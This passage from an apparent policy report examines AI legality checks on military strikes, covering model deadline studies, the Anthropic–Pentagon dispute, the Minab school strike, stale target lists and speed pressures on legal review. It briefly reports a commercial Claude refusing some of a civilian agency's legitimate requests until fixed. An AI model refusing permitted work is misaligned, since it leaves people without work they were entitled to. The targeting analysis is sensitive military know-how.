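Models are also poor at keeping track of time on their own. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested pairs of AI models negotiating a job contract within four to six minutes. Two copies of GPT-5.1's chat version reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told only the total time at the start, and in 32% when each message also stated how many seconds remained. The same model almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, so it was able to negotiate.

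A vague reminder to act with urgency worked even better than the countdown. That is encouraging for a negotiation, where the aim is to agree before time runs out, but a legality check has no reason to favour agreement. Given the panic that Wu and colleagues saw, the same reminder might get more answers in on time but make more of them wrong. Results also varied between models. When Qwen3-8B knew only the total time, it closed 31% of deals without reasoning and none with it, because reasoning used up most of the time.

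Giving a model a clock is not enough either. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a timer and three-quarters of the time they normally needed. GPT-5.1 finished on time in 33% to 48% of cases, depending on the test, and on two of the three tests it checked the timer in only 8% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer in every case but still finished on time in only 33% to 75%. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a reward that fell to zero if an answer was late. It met the deadline in 52% to 56% of cases, compared with 30% to 48% for the similarly sized Qwen3-8B. Training helps, but nobody should rely on a model to enforce its own deadline when it is late almost half the time.

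A more robust approach is to request both a fast answer and a reasoned one at the start, and to use the reasoned one if it arrives in time. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this rule by replaying recorded answers. It did slightly better than the best single mode at each deadline, but cost 1.78 times as much as requesting the reasoned answer alone. A smaller live trial was inconclusive. For strikes, the fast answer should probably be able to stop an attack but not approve one, because fast answers are least reliable on the difficult cases that make the reasoned answer late.

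### Can a supplier's limits cause the delay?

A commander might also get no answer because the company that makes the model forbids that use. This worry came up in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

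The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about a conversation on missile defence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people close to the administration, who say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. A defence official gave a similar account in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), summarising the reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

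Anthropic called this "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have allowed missile defence. The two reports date the conversation about a month apart, and neither includes a record that would settle what Amodei said.

If the Pentagon's account is right, the objection about timing is strong. Michael later described a scenario with 90 seconds to counter a hypersonic missile, according to Fine Day Radio's *Pentagon Tech Chief Reveals Clash With AI Company Over Autonomous Weapons*. Nobody could negotiate an exemption in that time. A Pentagon official also complained more broadly to Albergotti that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Even with a generous list of exceptions, staff could be left working out mid-operation whether their case was on it. On Anthropic's account, the contract would have settled the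 missile question beforehand, so no call would have been necessary.

Court findings make a delay at the moment of use look unlikely. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) found that the limits on the military's use of the model were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with the model. The government version included a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

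An appeals court was more receptive to the Pentagon's concerns. Applying a different law, it voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael had worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working, after an executive asked about Claude's role in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

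Neither the press reports nor the court documents describe a supplier's limits delaying a strike. The closest case to a real interruption involved a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. For a legality check, then, a new version refusing requests the old one answered is a greater danger than a company blocking a particular strike. An army can guard against this by testing each new version on its own cases and keeping the old one running until the new one passes.

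### The case for holding and the case for proceeding

The best argument for holding is that the army can often strike later but cannot undo a strike. In the invented example, 188 lawful strikes had to wait. If 150 of those targets were still there when the answer came a few minutes later, holding lost the army 38 lawful strikes and prevented 12 unlawful ones. The Protocol's rule on doubt also supports holding.

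A late answer from a machine does not necessarily mean there is doubt about the target. The legal adviser may already have reviewed the strike, and the commander may have excellent evidence. Commanders lawfully approve strikes today without any machine check, and an army that held every attack because a server was slow would be going further than the law requires. But the commander may not treat a missing answer as clearance. If the check was supposed to supply part of the verification, somebody else must do that part or have a good reason why it isn't feasible.

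The case for proceeding is strongest when waiting also kills people, as the crew of the Vincennes knew from the attack on the Stark. A missile launcher that gets away may destroy a barracks or an apartment block an hour later. The enemy can also exploit a rule to hold fire until the review is finished. It could jam the link to the data centre, or put out dozens of decoy launchers so that review requests overload the server and the real launcher escapes while its request is waiting.

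If a strike can proceed by default when no answer comes in time, army staff who find the check a nuisance can avoid it by submitting the file with ten seconds to go. Decoys would do damage under this rule too, because once they overloaded the server, strikes would go ahead unchecked on anything that resembled a launcher, including a civilian lorry.

In the example, holding fire delays 188 lawful strikes to stop 12 unlawful ones, or about 16 delays for each unlawful strike stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delays do. Delaying 16 attacks on warehouses by a few minutes does very little harm, while delaying 16 attacks on launchers that are about to fire could lead to hundreds of deaths. This calculation can help a commander choose a default for a class of targets, but it can't justify an individual attack that the commander has reason to think unlawful.

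### Rules in between

Commanders can do better than a single default for everything. The table applies three compromises to the same 1,000 strikes, using further invented assumptions.

| If the answer is late | Unlawful strikes stopped, of 20 | Lawful strikes held, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 7.2 | 0 |
| Proceed, but abort if "unlawful" arrives before impact | 12.6 | 0 |
| Hold, unless friendly forces are under attack | 17.2 | 160 |
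| Pass to the legal adviser, and hold if there is no reply | 18.6 | 94 |
| Hold | 19.2 | 188 |

The figure for **proceeding with a chance to abort** is based on the assumption that in half of the late cases, the answer still arrives while the crew can divert the weapon. That might be realistic for a cruise missile with a long flight, but it is impossible for an artillery shell. The rule also reverses the effect of a breakdown, because a lost message now means that the weapon hits. The rule doesn't satisfy the law by itself, because the duty to cancel an attack applies in addition to the duty to verify the target, so the option to abort can't replace checks that were feasible before launch.

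**Hold unless friendly forces are under attack.** This example assumes that 30 of the 200 late cases involve troops under attack, and that two of those strikes are unlawful. The exception covers the situations where delay is most dangerous, and it resembles existing practice, in which self-defence strikes already skip some procedures. Its weakness is that staff could stretch "under attack" to include suspected hostile intent. If that put 100 of the late cases in this class, six of them unlawful, the number of unlawful strikes stopped would fall to 13.2. An exception limited to troops actually taking fire would be harder to stretch, but it would still leave out a launcher about to fire at a town.

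**Passing the case to a named person** does best in the table, assuming the legal adviser can decide half of the late cases in time and is as accurate as the machine. But the adviser needs time to read the file, which shortens the model's deadline. If the opportunity lasts four minutes and the adviser needs two, the model has only two minutes before it must hand over the case. The adviser also has to be awake and free, and the same surge that slows the server will fill the adviser's queue. A short list of what the model has and hasn't verified would help. A verdict from an unfinished review would be riskier, because people in a hurry lean on automated advice.

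NATO commanders could combine these rules by adding a column for late legality checks to the matrix they already prepare for time-sensitive targets. For a wanted person in a known house, the entry might be "hold". For a missile launcher preparing to fire, it might refer the question to the legal adviser. If the adviser can't be reached, the commander would decide based on the evidence of identity and the damage estimate.

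To fill in that column sensibly, an army needs to know whether strikes whose checks run late are more likely to be unlawful. It can find out with little effort by letting the model finish every late check, even after the strike has gone ahead or been cancelled, and having lawyers review a sample of both late and on-time cases. If 6% of the late cases turned out to be unlawful and only 1% of the on-time ones, as in the example, a default of proceeding would be very hard to defend.

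## Can the legal reasoning be done before the target appears?

Armed forces can do much of the legal reasoning for a strike before the target appears, which leaves less to finish before the deadline. They can't know in advance who will be near the target, what the strike will gain or whether a building's use will have changed, so the reliability of an advance approval depends on the latest check of those facts. In the strike on the girls' school in Minab, the approval was old and apparently no one rechecked the facts.

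### What armed forces settle in advance

Under the standing US rules of engagement, a senior authority can declare an enemy force hostile. Troops may then attack any member of that force without waiting for a hostile act, unless that person is wounded, surrendering or otherwise protected. Commanders and lawyers have already decided that the law permits attacks on the force, so a soldier mainly has to know whether the person in view belongs to it.

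| Settled in advance | The legal question behind it | The question left for the moment |
|---|---|---|
| A force declared hostile | May troops attack these people before they threaten anyone? | Do they belong to that force? |
| No-strike list | Does the law protect this place? | Is the aim point on the list, or close to an entry? |
| Approved class of target, such as missile launchers | Does destroying one offer a definite military advantage? | Is this object a launcher? |
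| Delegated authority | Who may weigh civilian harm against that advantage? | Does this strike fall within the officer's limits? |
| Limit on expected civilian harm | Is the expected harm serious enough for a higher commander to decide? | Is the estimate above the limit? |

The questions in the last column are quicker to answer, but not always easy. When fighters wear no uniforms, establishing that someone belongs to the hostile force may take longer than everything else.

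A limit on expected harm also does not settle whether a strike is proportionate. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the Defense Secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* that July that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that the Secretary had approved them all. The limit determined only who had to review a strike, and a strike below it could still be disproportionate if the target had little military value.

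### Storing conclusions with their conditions

A model could prepare in the same way, but in more detail. Suppose launchers have often used the road beside the row of houses. Overnight, a model studies the road, the houses, the rules of engagement and the available weapons, then works through the likely cases. One stored conclusion might be that firing a small missile at a launcher in the lay-by is lawful if

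- a sensor has identified the launcher within the last two minutes,
- the launcher is carrying a missile or the crew is loading one,
- operators can see no more than two people within 30 metres, and
- an image from the past week shows no change in how people use the nearest houses.

The legal adviser reviews the conclusion and its four conditions in the morning. When a launcher appears, the system marks each condition as met, not met or unknown, and the stored conclusion applies only if all four are met. "Unknown" has to count against the strike, because otherwise a broken camera would make approval more likely.

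If the model writes 20 tokens on each of the four conditions, it needs 80 tokens, which take 1.3 seconds at GPT-6 Astra's 62 tokens a second. The 2,000 reasoning tokens in the earlier example took 32 seconds. The adviser may save more time than the model, because they have already read the argument and only have to check four short lines. That could take ten seconds instead of 75.

Preparing the reasoning in advance also takes time. Four weapons, five places on the road and six levels of expected harm make 120 cases, and an adviser who spent two minutes on each would need four hours. Some situations will still match none of them, and staff or software may then pick the nearest stored case and overlook the difference, such as a fuel lorry parked beside the launcher. A situation that matches no stored case should go to a full check.

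The system also has to keep track of which conclusions depend on which facts. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes software that records the reasons for each belief, so that when a reason fails, the program can find and revise everything that depended on it. In a legality check, after a report that a family had moved into the end house, the system would suspend every stored approval that assumed the house was empty.

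### Reasoning before the question arrives

Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2025) tested the general idea in *Sleep-time Compute*. They split school and competition maths problems into background information and a final question. The model first saw only the background, worked out quantities that might be useful, and wrote them into a new version of the background. It then received the question and used these notes to answer it.

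Models with notes needed about a fifth as much reasoning after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy as models without them. Putting more work into the notes raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. When several questions shared one background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computing in advance is cheaper than computing while somebody waits. An army might see a similar benefit if it expected many strikes in one area.

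A fivefold reduction would cut the reasoning in the earlier example from 2,000 tokens to 400 and save about 26 seconds. But the experiment used maths problems, which have exact answers, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the law of war.

The benefit was greatest when the final question was easy to predict from the background. A launcher on a road that launchers often use is much easier to predict than a stranger digging beside another road. On a software task, notes prepared in advance helped when the model had little time to reason afterwards, but with plenty of time it could do better without them.

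The experiment left out the main difficulty in targeting, because the background was still true when the question arrived.

### What has to wait

Some legally relevant facts depend on the moment of attack, because Article 52 requires the military advantage to exist at that time. A bridge may meet this test while an armoured column is approaching and fail it after the column has crossed. Destroying a launcher that has fired its last missile still offers an advantage if the crew can reload it, but a smaller one.

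The number of people nearby changes faster. Staff can prepare one estimate for a weekday morning and another for the middle of the night, but these are averages and can't account for a funeral that has brought 60 people into the street.

A building's use is the easiest of the three facts to neglect because it usually changes slowly. An entry on a target list may stay correct for ten years, so staff come to rely on it, and the entry looks the same after it becomes wrong.

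### The school in Minab

The building of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran was once part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but a fence had separated the two since at least 2016. In satellite images, The New York Times (2026) also found three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Amnesty International (2026) found an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, showing people in front of the school.

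The US and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and that morning the school's staff were sending the children home because of it. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the school's first message and the strike. The first missile hit at about 11.20. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said it struck an area where the principal had sheltered some of the pupils. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, records these accounts. Most sources describe two missiles, though an Iranian official spoke of three.

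The death tolls vary, but the better-documented ones are close together. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and by 11 March Iranian officials were reporting at least 175. In April the Minab prosecutor announced a final count of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child. Airwars lists at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes a higher toll, 168 children and 14 teachers, to Iranian state media. The 168 is probably the earlier total, misreported as the number of children.

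The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. The *Times* reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had also found US forces responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran and still said in June, "I don't think it was us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By then the military had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

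#### How the old record survived

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military leaders who said the school compound would have been a deliberate target rather than one found in a hurry. It probably came from a list that the United States had built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. But a lawyer reviewing a record that labelled the building as military would have had little reason to object.

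According to the preliminary findings, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Staff are supposed to update older records with newer images from another agency. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

Later reports describe several missed chances to correct the target entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which found that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst's digital tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Defense Secretary in a July letter why the school had stayed on the list for years after this warning.

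The Decoder also reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, its age can't be the whole explanation, because a picture from 2019 would have been taken at least three years after the fence went up and two years after the play area became visible. Somebody apparently looked at a picture of a school and didn't recognize it as one, or checked the coordinates without looking for changes.

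The New Arab reports that, according to CNN's sources, the targeting platform showed staff warnings to verify old intelligence again, and officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". This is the most serious allegation, and it rests on three unnamed people. It matters a great deal whether the warning was specific to this building or appeared on thousands of old entries, because staff soon stop reading an alert they see on every second record.

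According to Albergotti, reviewers normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike as a further safeguard, and can ask for software to compare old and new images. Nobody has publicly established whether they requested that comparison here, or whether Central Command used another safeguard, the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. One former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

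AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports a UN fact-finding mission's finding that US forces relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that is right, the strike may have relied on both a recent report about a person and an old record of a building, though the accounts from US officials concentrate on the old record.

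#### What AI had to do with it

Early on, officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built and maintained the target list. Albergotti adds that an internet search could have prevented the strike.

The later reports are less favourable. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts, whereas Erfan's headline mentions only AI.

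The two accounts can both be true. The record was wrong years before the war, so the mistake did not require an AI system to invent a target. Staff may still have relied on software to catch errors that analysts used to look for. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials saying that the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons, but that describes the campaign as a whole. No public evidence establishes what Maven or Claude did with this building. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, "overreliance" could mean that someone skipped looking at an image, that nobody questioned a ranking, or something in between.

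#### The investigation and the law

The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month. By mid-October the report had been almost finished for months, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the strongly partisan site Crust News, attributes this account to Bloomberg.

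In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that US forces aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, which amounts to recklessness. It did not find that anyone knew the building was a school and attacked it for that reason. The State Department did not accept the report as credible. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

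The finding of recklessness depends on what particular people knew, which outsiders can't yet judge. The case that US forces breached the duty to verify is much stronger. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that US forces had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. The building was a fixed target on an existing list, there were images of the changes, and US forces chose when the war began. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse, even if the staff on duty that morning were very busy.

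### A long process and an old fact

Minab had years of preparation, which is supposed to be the advantage of deliberate targeting. Reviewers apparently confirmed the entry each time without new evidence. A recently approved record can therefore rest on a very old fact, and for a school or a clinic the age of that fact matters more than the approval date.

The same thing happened in 1999, when the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The bombing killed three Chinese citizens. When several offices handle a target, each can reasonably believe that another has checked it.

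Even a low rate of change adds up if nobody looks. Suppose a list is correct at the start and 3% of the correct entries become wrong each year. After *t* years without a check, the share that is wrong is

1 − 0.97^t

After seven years, about 19% of the entries would be outdated, or 192 on a list of 1,000. Most of these errors would not endanger civilians. For example, a listed depot might now be empty. If one in 20 of the outdated entries had become a home, school or clinic, the list would contain about ten such places.

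The 3% is invented, but the calculation shows how often an army would need to check its entries. With the three-to-five-year checks that Woodcock and Dorsey describe, about 9% of entries would be wrong just before a three-year check and 14% just before a five-year one. To keep errors below 5%, staff would have to check every 20 months, and to keep them below 1%, every four months.

These intervals assume that a check finds every error. If an annual check finds 80% of them, the share of wrong entries eventually cycles between about 0.7% just after a check and 3.7% just before the next. If the reviewers only reread the old file, they find no errors, and the share is still 19% after seven years, even though every entry has a new date.

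### Expiry dates and fresh checks

The period before an approval expires should start on the date of the evidence, not the date of the last signature. The facts behind an approval should have separate expiry dates because they go out of date at different speeds. The periods below are suggestions that an army would have to test against its own records.

| Fact | How long an approval might rely on it | What should end it sooner |
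|---|---|---|
| The rule that applies | Until somebody changes it | New rules of engagement or legal advice |
| Use of a fixed building | Four months, plus a new look in the last 48 hours | A new fence or entrance, or an analyst's note |
| Military value of the target | A day or two during a campaign | The enemy leaves, or another strike achieves the aim |
| Position of a mobile launcher | A minute or two | Sensors lose track of it |
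| People nearby | As short a time as the weapon allows | Anyone new coming into view |

When a date passes, the approval should stop working. A warning that staff can click away will fail when they are busiest, as it reportedly did before Minab. There may be good reasons to strike on an expired fact, for example if a launcher is about to fire and clouds hide the houses. Then a named officer should have to record which fact has expired and why nobody could renew it. The record would help investigators, and having to write it would discourage casual exceptions.

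A fresh check also needs evidence that the original analysts did not use. For a building, that could be a new image, a public map, a business listing or the school's own website. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any flags. An analyst might then spend a few minutes on an error in a public map, but a correct entry could prevent a strike on a school. A missing entry would not rule out a protected site, since many clinics and shelters are not listed.

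Language models could do much of this before a war. At 2,400 tokens per record, GPT-6 Astra would write its reasoning and answers for 1,000 target records in about 11 hours, or in a little over half an hour if 20 copies shared the work. That is fast enough to repeat every night, but the model would need access to new images and to notes in other systems, such as the analyst's 2019 note.

People would still have to look at the images. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare an old image with a new one, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. That seems feasible for a force that chooses the day its campaign begins. If the staff could check only 600 targets in time, the force could strike those first and leave the other 400 fixed sites for the following days.

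## Do demands for speed make legal review shallower?

Faster targeting makes legal review shallower if the number of strikes grows faster than the capacity to review them. The US military struck targets in Iran at a very high rate in 2026, after weakening some of the offices that help protect civilians. But it has not published how long its lawyers spent on each target, so outsiders can't tell how much shallower the review became, if at all.

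### The official case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a January memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people intend. The memo also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute.

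Most of this concerns how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast a commander decides to strike, and Hegseth does not mention legal review of strikes. But one project in the memo would develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth later told senators AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles". According to CNN, he also assured them that "humans make decisions".

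The strongest official claim about speed comes from Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he told a House subcommittee in May that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks, and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. Stanley doesn't explain which steps take seconds. Nobody can read a target file that quickly, so the figure probably covers a narrower task, such as matching a detected object to an available weapon.

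European armies want similar numbers. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) cites a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. A US colonel in Europe told Army Times that processing 1,500 a day was "beyond the human scope" (*US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily*, 2026).

The military case for these numbers is serious. A Russian army in the field has hundreds of guns, radars, drone crews and headquarters, many of which move or hide soon after they transmit. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* warns that NATO can't strike the hundreds of targets a day that a war against an equally strong enemy would require. It proposes a fully digital system that could raise capacity more than tenfold without adding targeting staff. If the number of lawyers also stayed the same, they would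 have less than a tenth as much time for each target.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Iran campaign reached more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes this as ten times what US forces could process before Maven. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets that the United States and Israel struck over 40 days, an average of 425 a day.

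Stanley said in a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI that the company's Grok model had contributed to Maven workflows used to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Reports that Grok generated those targets go further than the declaration. Just Security also cautions that nobody can be sure AI made the pace possible.

A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes 250 hours, which requires more than ten lawyers on duty at every moment, or about 21 people working 12-hour shifts. With *n* reviewers always on duty and *N* targets a day, the time for each target in minutes is

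1,440 × n / N

The 15 minutes is an assumption, since there is no published standard. The last row of the table uses a figure that Woodcock and Dorsey cite, a reported Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

| Targets a day | Reviewers on duty for 15 minutes each | Time for each target with five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 425 (average in Iran) | 4.4 | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 10.4 | 7.2 minutes |
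| 1,500 (US Army estimate for Europe) | 15.6 | 4.8 minutes |
| 3,000 (European general's aim) | 31 | 2.4 minutes |
| 24,000 (1,000 an hour) | 250 | 18 seconds |

Daily averages understate the pace of strikes in the busiest hours. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war. Five reviewers dividing those strikes among themselves would have had about four minutes for each.

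But strikes can come quickly even when lawyers have had time to review the targets beforehand. Tollast and colleagues think the opening attack was possible only because the attackers had decades of data on Iran. Five lawyers working eight hours a day for 60 days before the war could have spent almost two and a half hours on each of 1,000 targets.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets needed only a two-minute check on the day to confirm that nothing had changed. Five reviewers would have 28 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. If only 500 targets qualified for the short check, the reviewers would have about 12 minutes for each new one. The United States has not published the actual share of targets that needed only the short check.

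Earlier vetting helps only if it was sound and the facts are still current, as the Minab strike showed. The former intelligence analyst cited by Woodcock and Dorsey also alleged that only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran had ever been fully developed. A force also uses up its prepared targets as a war goes on. Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons, puts more emphasis on dynamic targets, for which much less can be reviewed in advance.

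### Where review could become thinner

The public evidence is strongest for staff cuts. Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force and described them as potential "roadblocks" to orders from the president, according to Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced it would lend military lawyers to immigration courts and US attorneys' offices.

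*Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Army Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun shutting down its programme to reduce civilian harm despite a legal duty to maintain it. The programme's specialists help commanders learn where civilians are, so losing them can leave a lawyer with poorer information about a target as well as less help. None of these sources establishes that fewer lawyers worked in the operations centres during the Iran campaign, or that officials made the cuts to speed up strikes. But if a centre lost half its lawyers and targets kept arriving at the same rate, the remaining lawyers would have half as much time for each one.

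Numerical thresholds can replace a proportionality judgment, but the evidence that they do is mixed. *+972 Magazine* reported that in Gaza the Israeli army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter marked by the Lavender system. The Israeli military denied this and said it assessed each target individually. If the report is right, a fixed number replaced much of the legal weighing. The American limit of 2003 determined only who had to approve a strike, but hurried staff may treat anything below such a limit as already approved.

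It is harder to show that reviewers ask fewer questions about each target. The clearest example is the reported 20 seconds spent on each Lavender name, but the people checking those nominations were intelligence officers, not lawyers. The warnings that officials reportedly ignored before the Minab strike are also relevant. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that speed and volume lead reviewers to ratify an output without questioning the intelligence behind it. That fits the research on hurried people and automated advice, but nobody has published a measurement of this effect in a legal office.

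**Approval by exception**, where people look only at cases that software flags, is an official aim in Britain. Slides from a March 2026 industry day, quoted by Tollast and colleagues, list "automation by default, human by exception" among the principles of the body responsible for the Digital Targeting Web. The slides do not establish that Britain will handle legal review this way, and other British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement".

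Review by exception may catch more or fewer unlawful strikes than a quick look at every target. With 3,000 targets a day and five reviewers, each target gets 2.4 minutes. If software flags 150 of them for review, each flagged target gets 48 minutes and the other 2,850 get none. Suppose a 2.4-minute look catches half the unlawful strikes and a 48-minute review catches 90% of the unlawful strikes among the flagged targets. Review by exception then catches more only if the software flags at least 56% of the unlawful strikes, since 0.56 × 0.9 is about 0.5. An army would have to measure that share before relying on the method, and keep measuring it by sending lawyers a random sample of unflagged targets.

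The worry that checklists will replace judgment so far rests on argument rather than evidence. In WARBENCH, an expert checklist helped models find more unlawful plans, so a checklist can make a quick review more thorough. It does harm if staff treat completing it as a substitute for judging proportionality.

According to Stanley's statement, the department's platform for AI models, GenAI.mil, hosts more than 60,000 agents, some of which give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". Stanley presents these agents as a replacement for static manuals, which suggests that they answer questions about the rules. He does not describe them reviewing target files. Still, an officer with two minutes left may be tempted to ask an agent instead of the lawyer.

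There is also no public evidence that armed forces choose smaller models for legality checks because they are quicker. Hegseth's memo instead favours the newest models, requiring suppliers to make them available to the department within 30 days of public release. That leaves little time to test a new version on legal cases, which is a different risk. The department also plans portable computers, some small enough for a backpack, that would keep working without a network. Units that rely on them would probably have to use smaller models, but the uses Stanley lists are analysing drone footage, sensor data and signals, and do not include legality checks.

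### A faster law for larger wars?

Some military lawyers think the greater danger is too much caution. Charles Pede, then the US Army's top lawyer, and Peter Hayden argued this in *The Eighteenth Gap* (2021). During two decades of counter-terrorism, US forces could often watch a single house for days, and they followed policies stricter than the law. Pede and Hayden feared that soldiers and the public now mistook those policies for legal duties. A commander fighting Russia or China might have no drone overhead and only minutes before enemy guns fired again. In their view, the law already lets that commander act on less information, and the army should train for it.

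The distinction between law and policy is sound. A rule that only a general may approve a strike expected to harm civilians is usually policy, so an army can drop it without breaking the law of war. The law does require the army to verify the target.

*Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (December 2025), by the Harvard Law School professor Modirzadeh, takes its title from a 2020 speech in which Pede described what a war between major powers would be like. Modirzadeh studied doctrine and planning documents and talked to current and former military legal advisers. She finds that the lawyers preparing for large wars favour operational speed and the military's own discretion over outside scrutiny and extensive protection for civilians. They present this as a modest clarification of the law, but she thinks it could reshape how the law is understood and applied.

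Demands for speed could make legal review shallower without anyone amending a treaty. Words such as "feasible" and "excessive" have no fixed values, so lawyers interpret them partly by what competent commanders do. If an army trains every officer to expect four minutes of review, four minutes may come to look reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey make the same argument about AI, warning that a high tempo could change the baseline for judging a "reasonable" commander.

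Modirzadeh also sets out possible replies, including that this is merely prudent planning and that such lawyering is better than none. Both have some merit. An army that has never thought about legal advice under bombardment may end up with no advice at all. But it could plan for having less time without planning for less protection, by training more lawyers, preparing more target files in advance or deciding which strikes can wait.

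The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Pede and Hayden do not propose attacks on civilians, and Modirzadeh accepts that their project does not reject the law. Much of the dispute is about whether restraints beyond the legal minimum are unnecessary or provide a margin for error. If review were perfect, an army could operate right up to the legal limit. But if reviewers sometimes miscount the people in a house, a stricter policy will prevent some unlawful strikes as well as some lawful ones. Haste makes such mistakes more likely, which is a reason to keep some margin when the pace rises.

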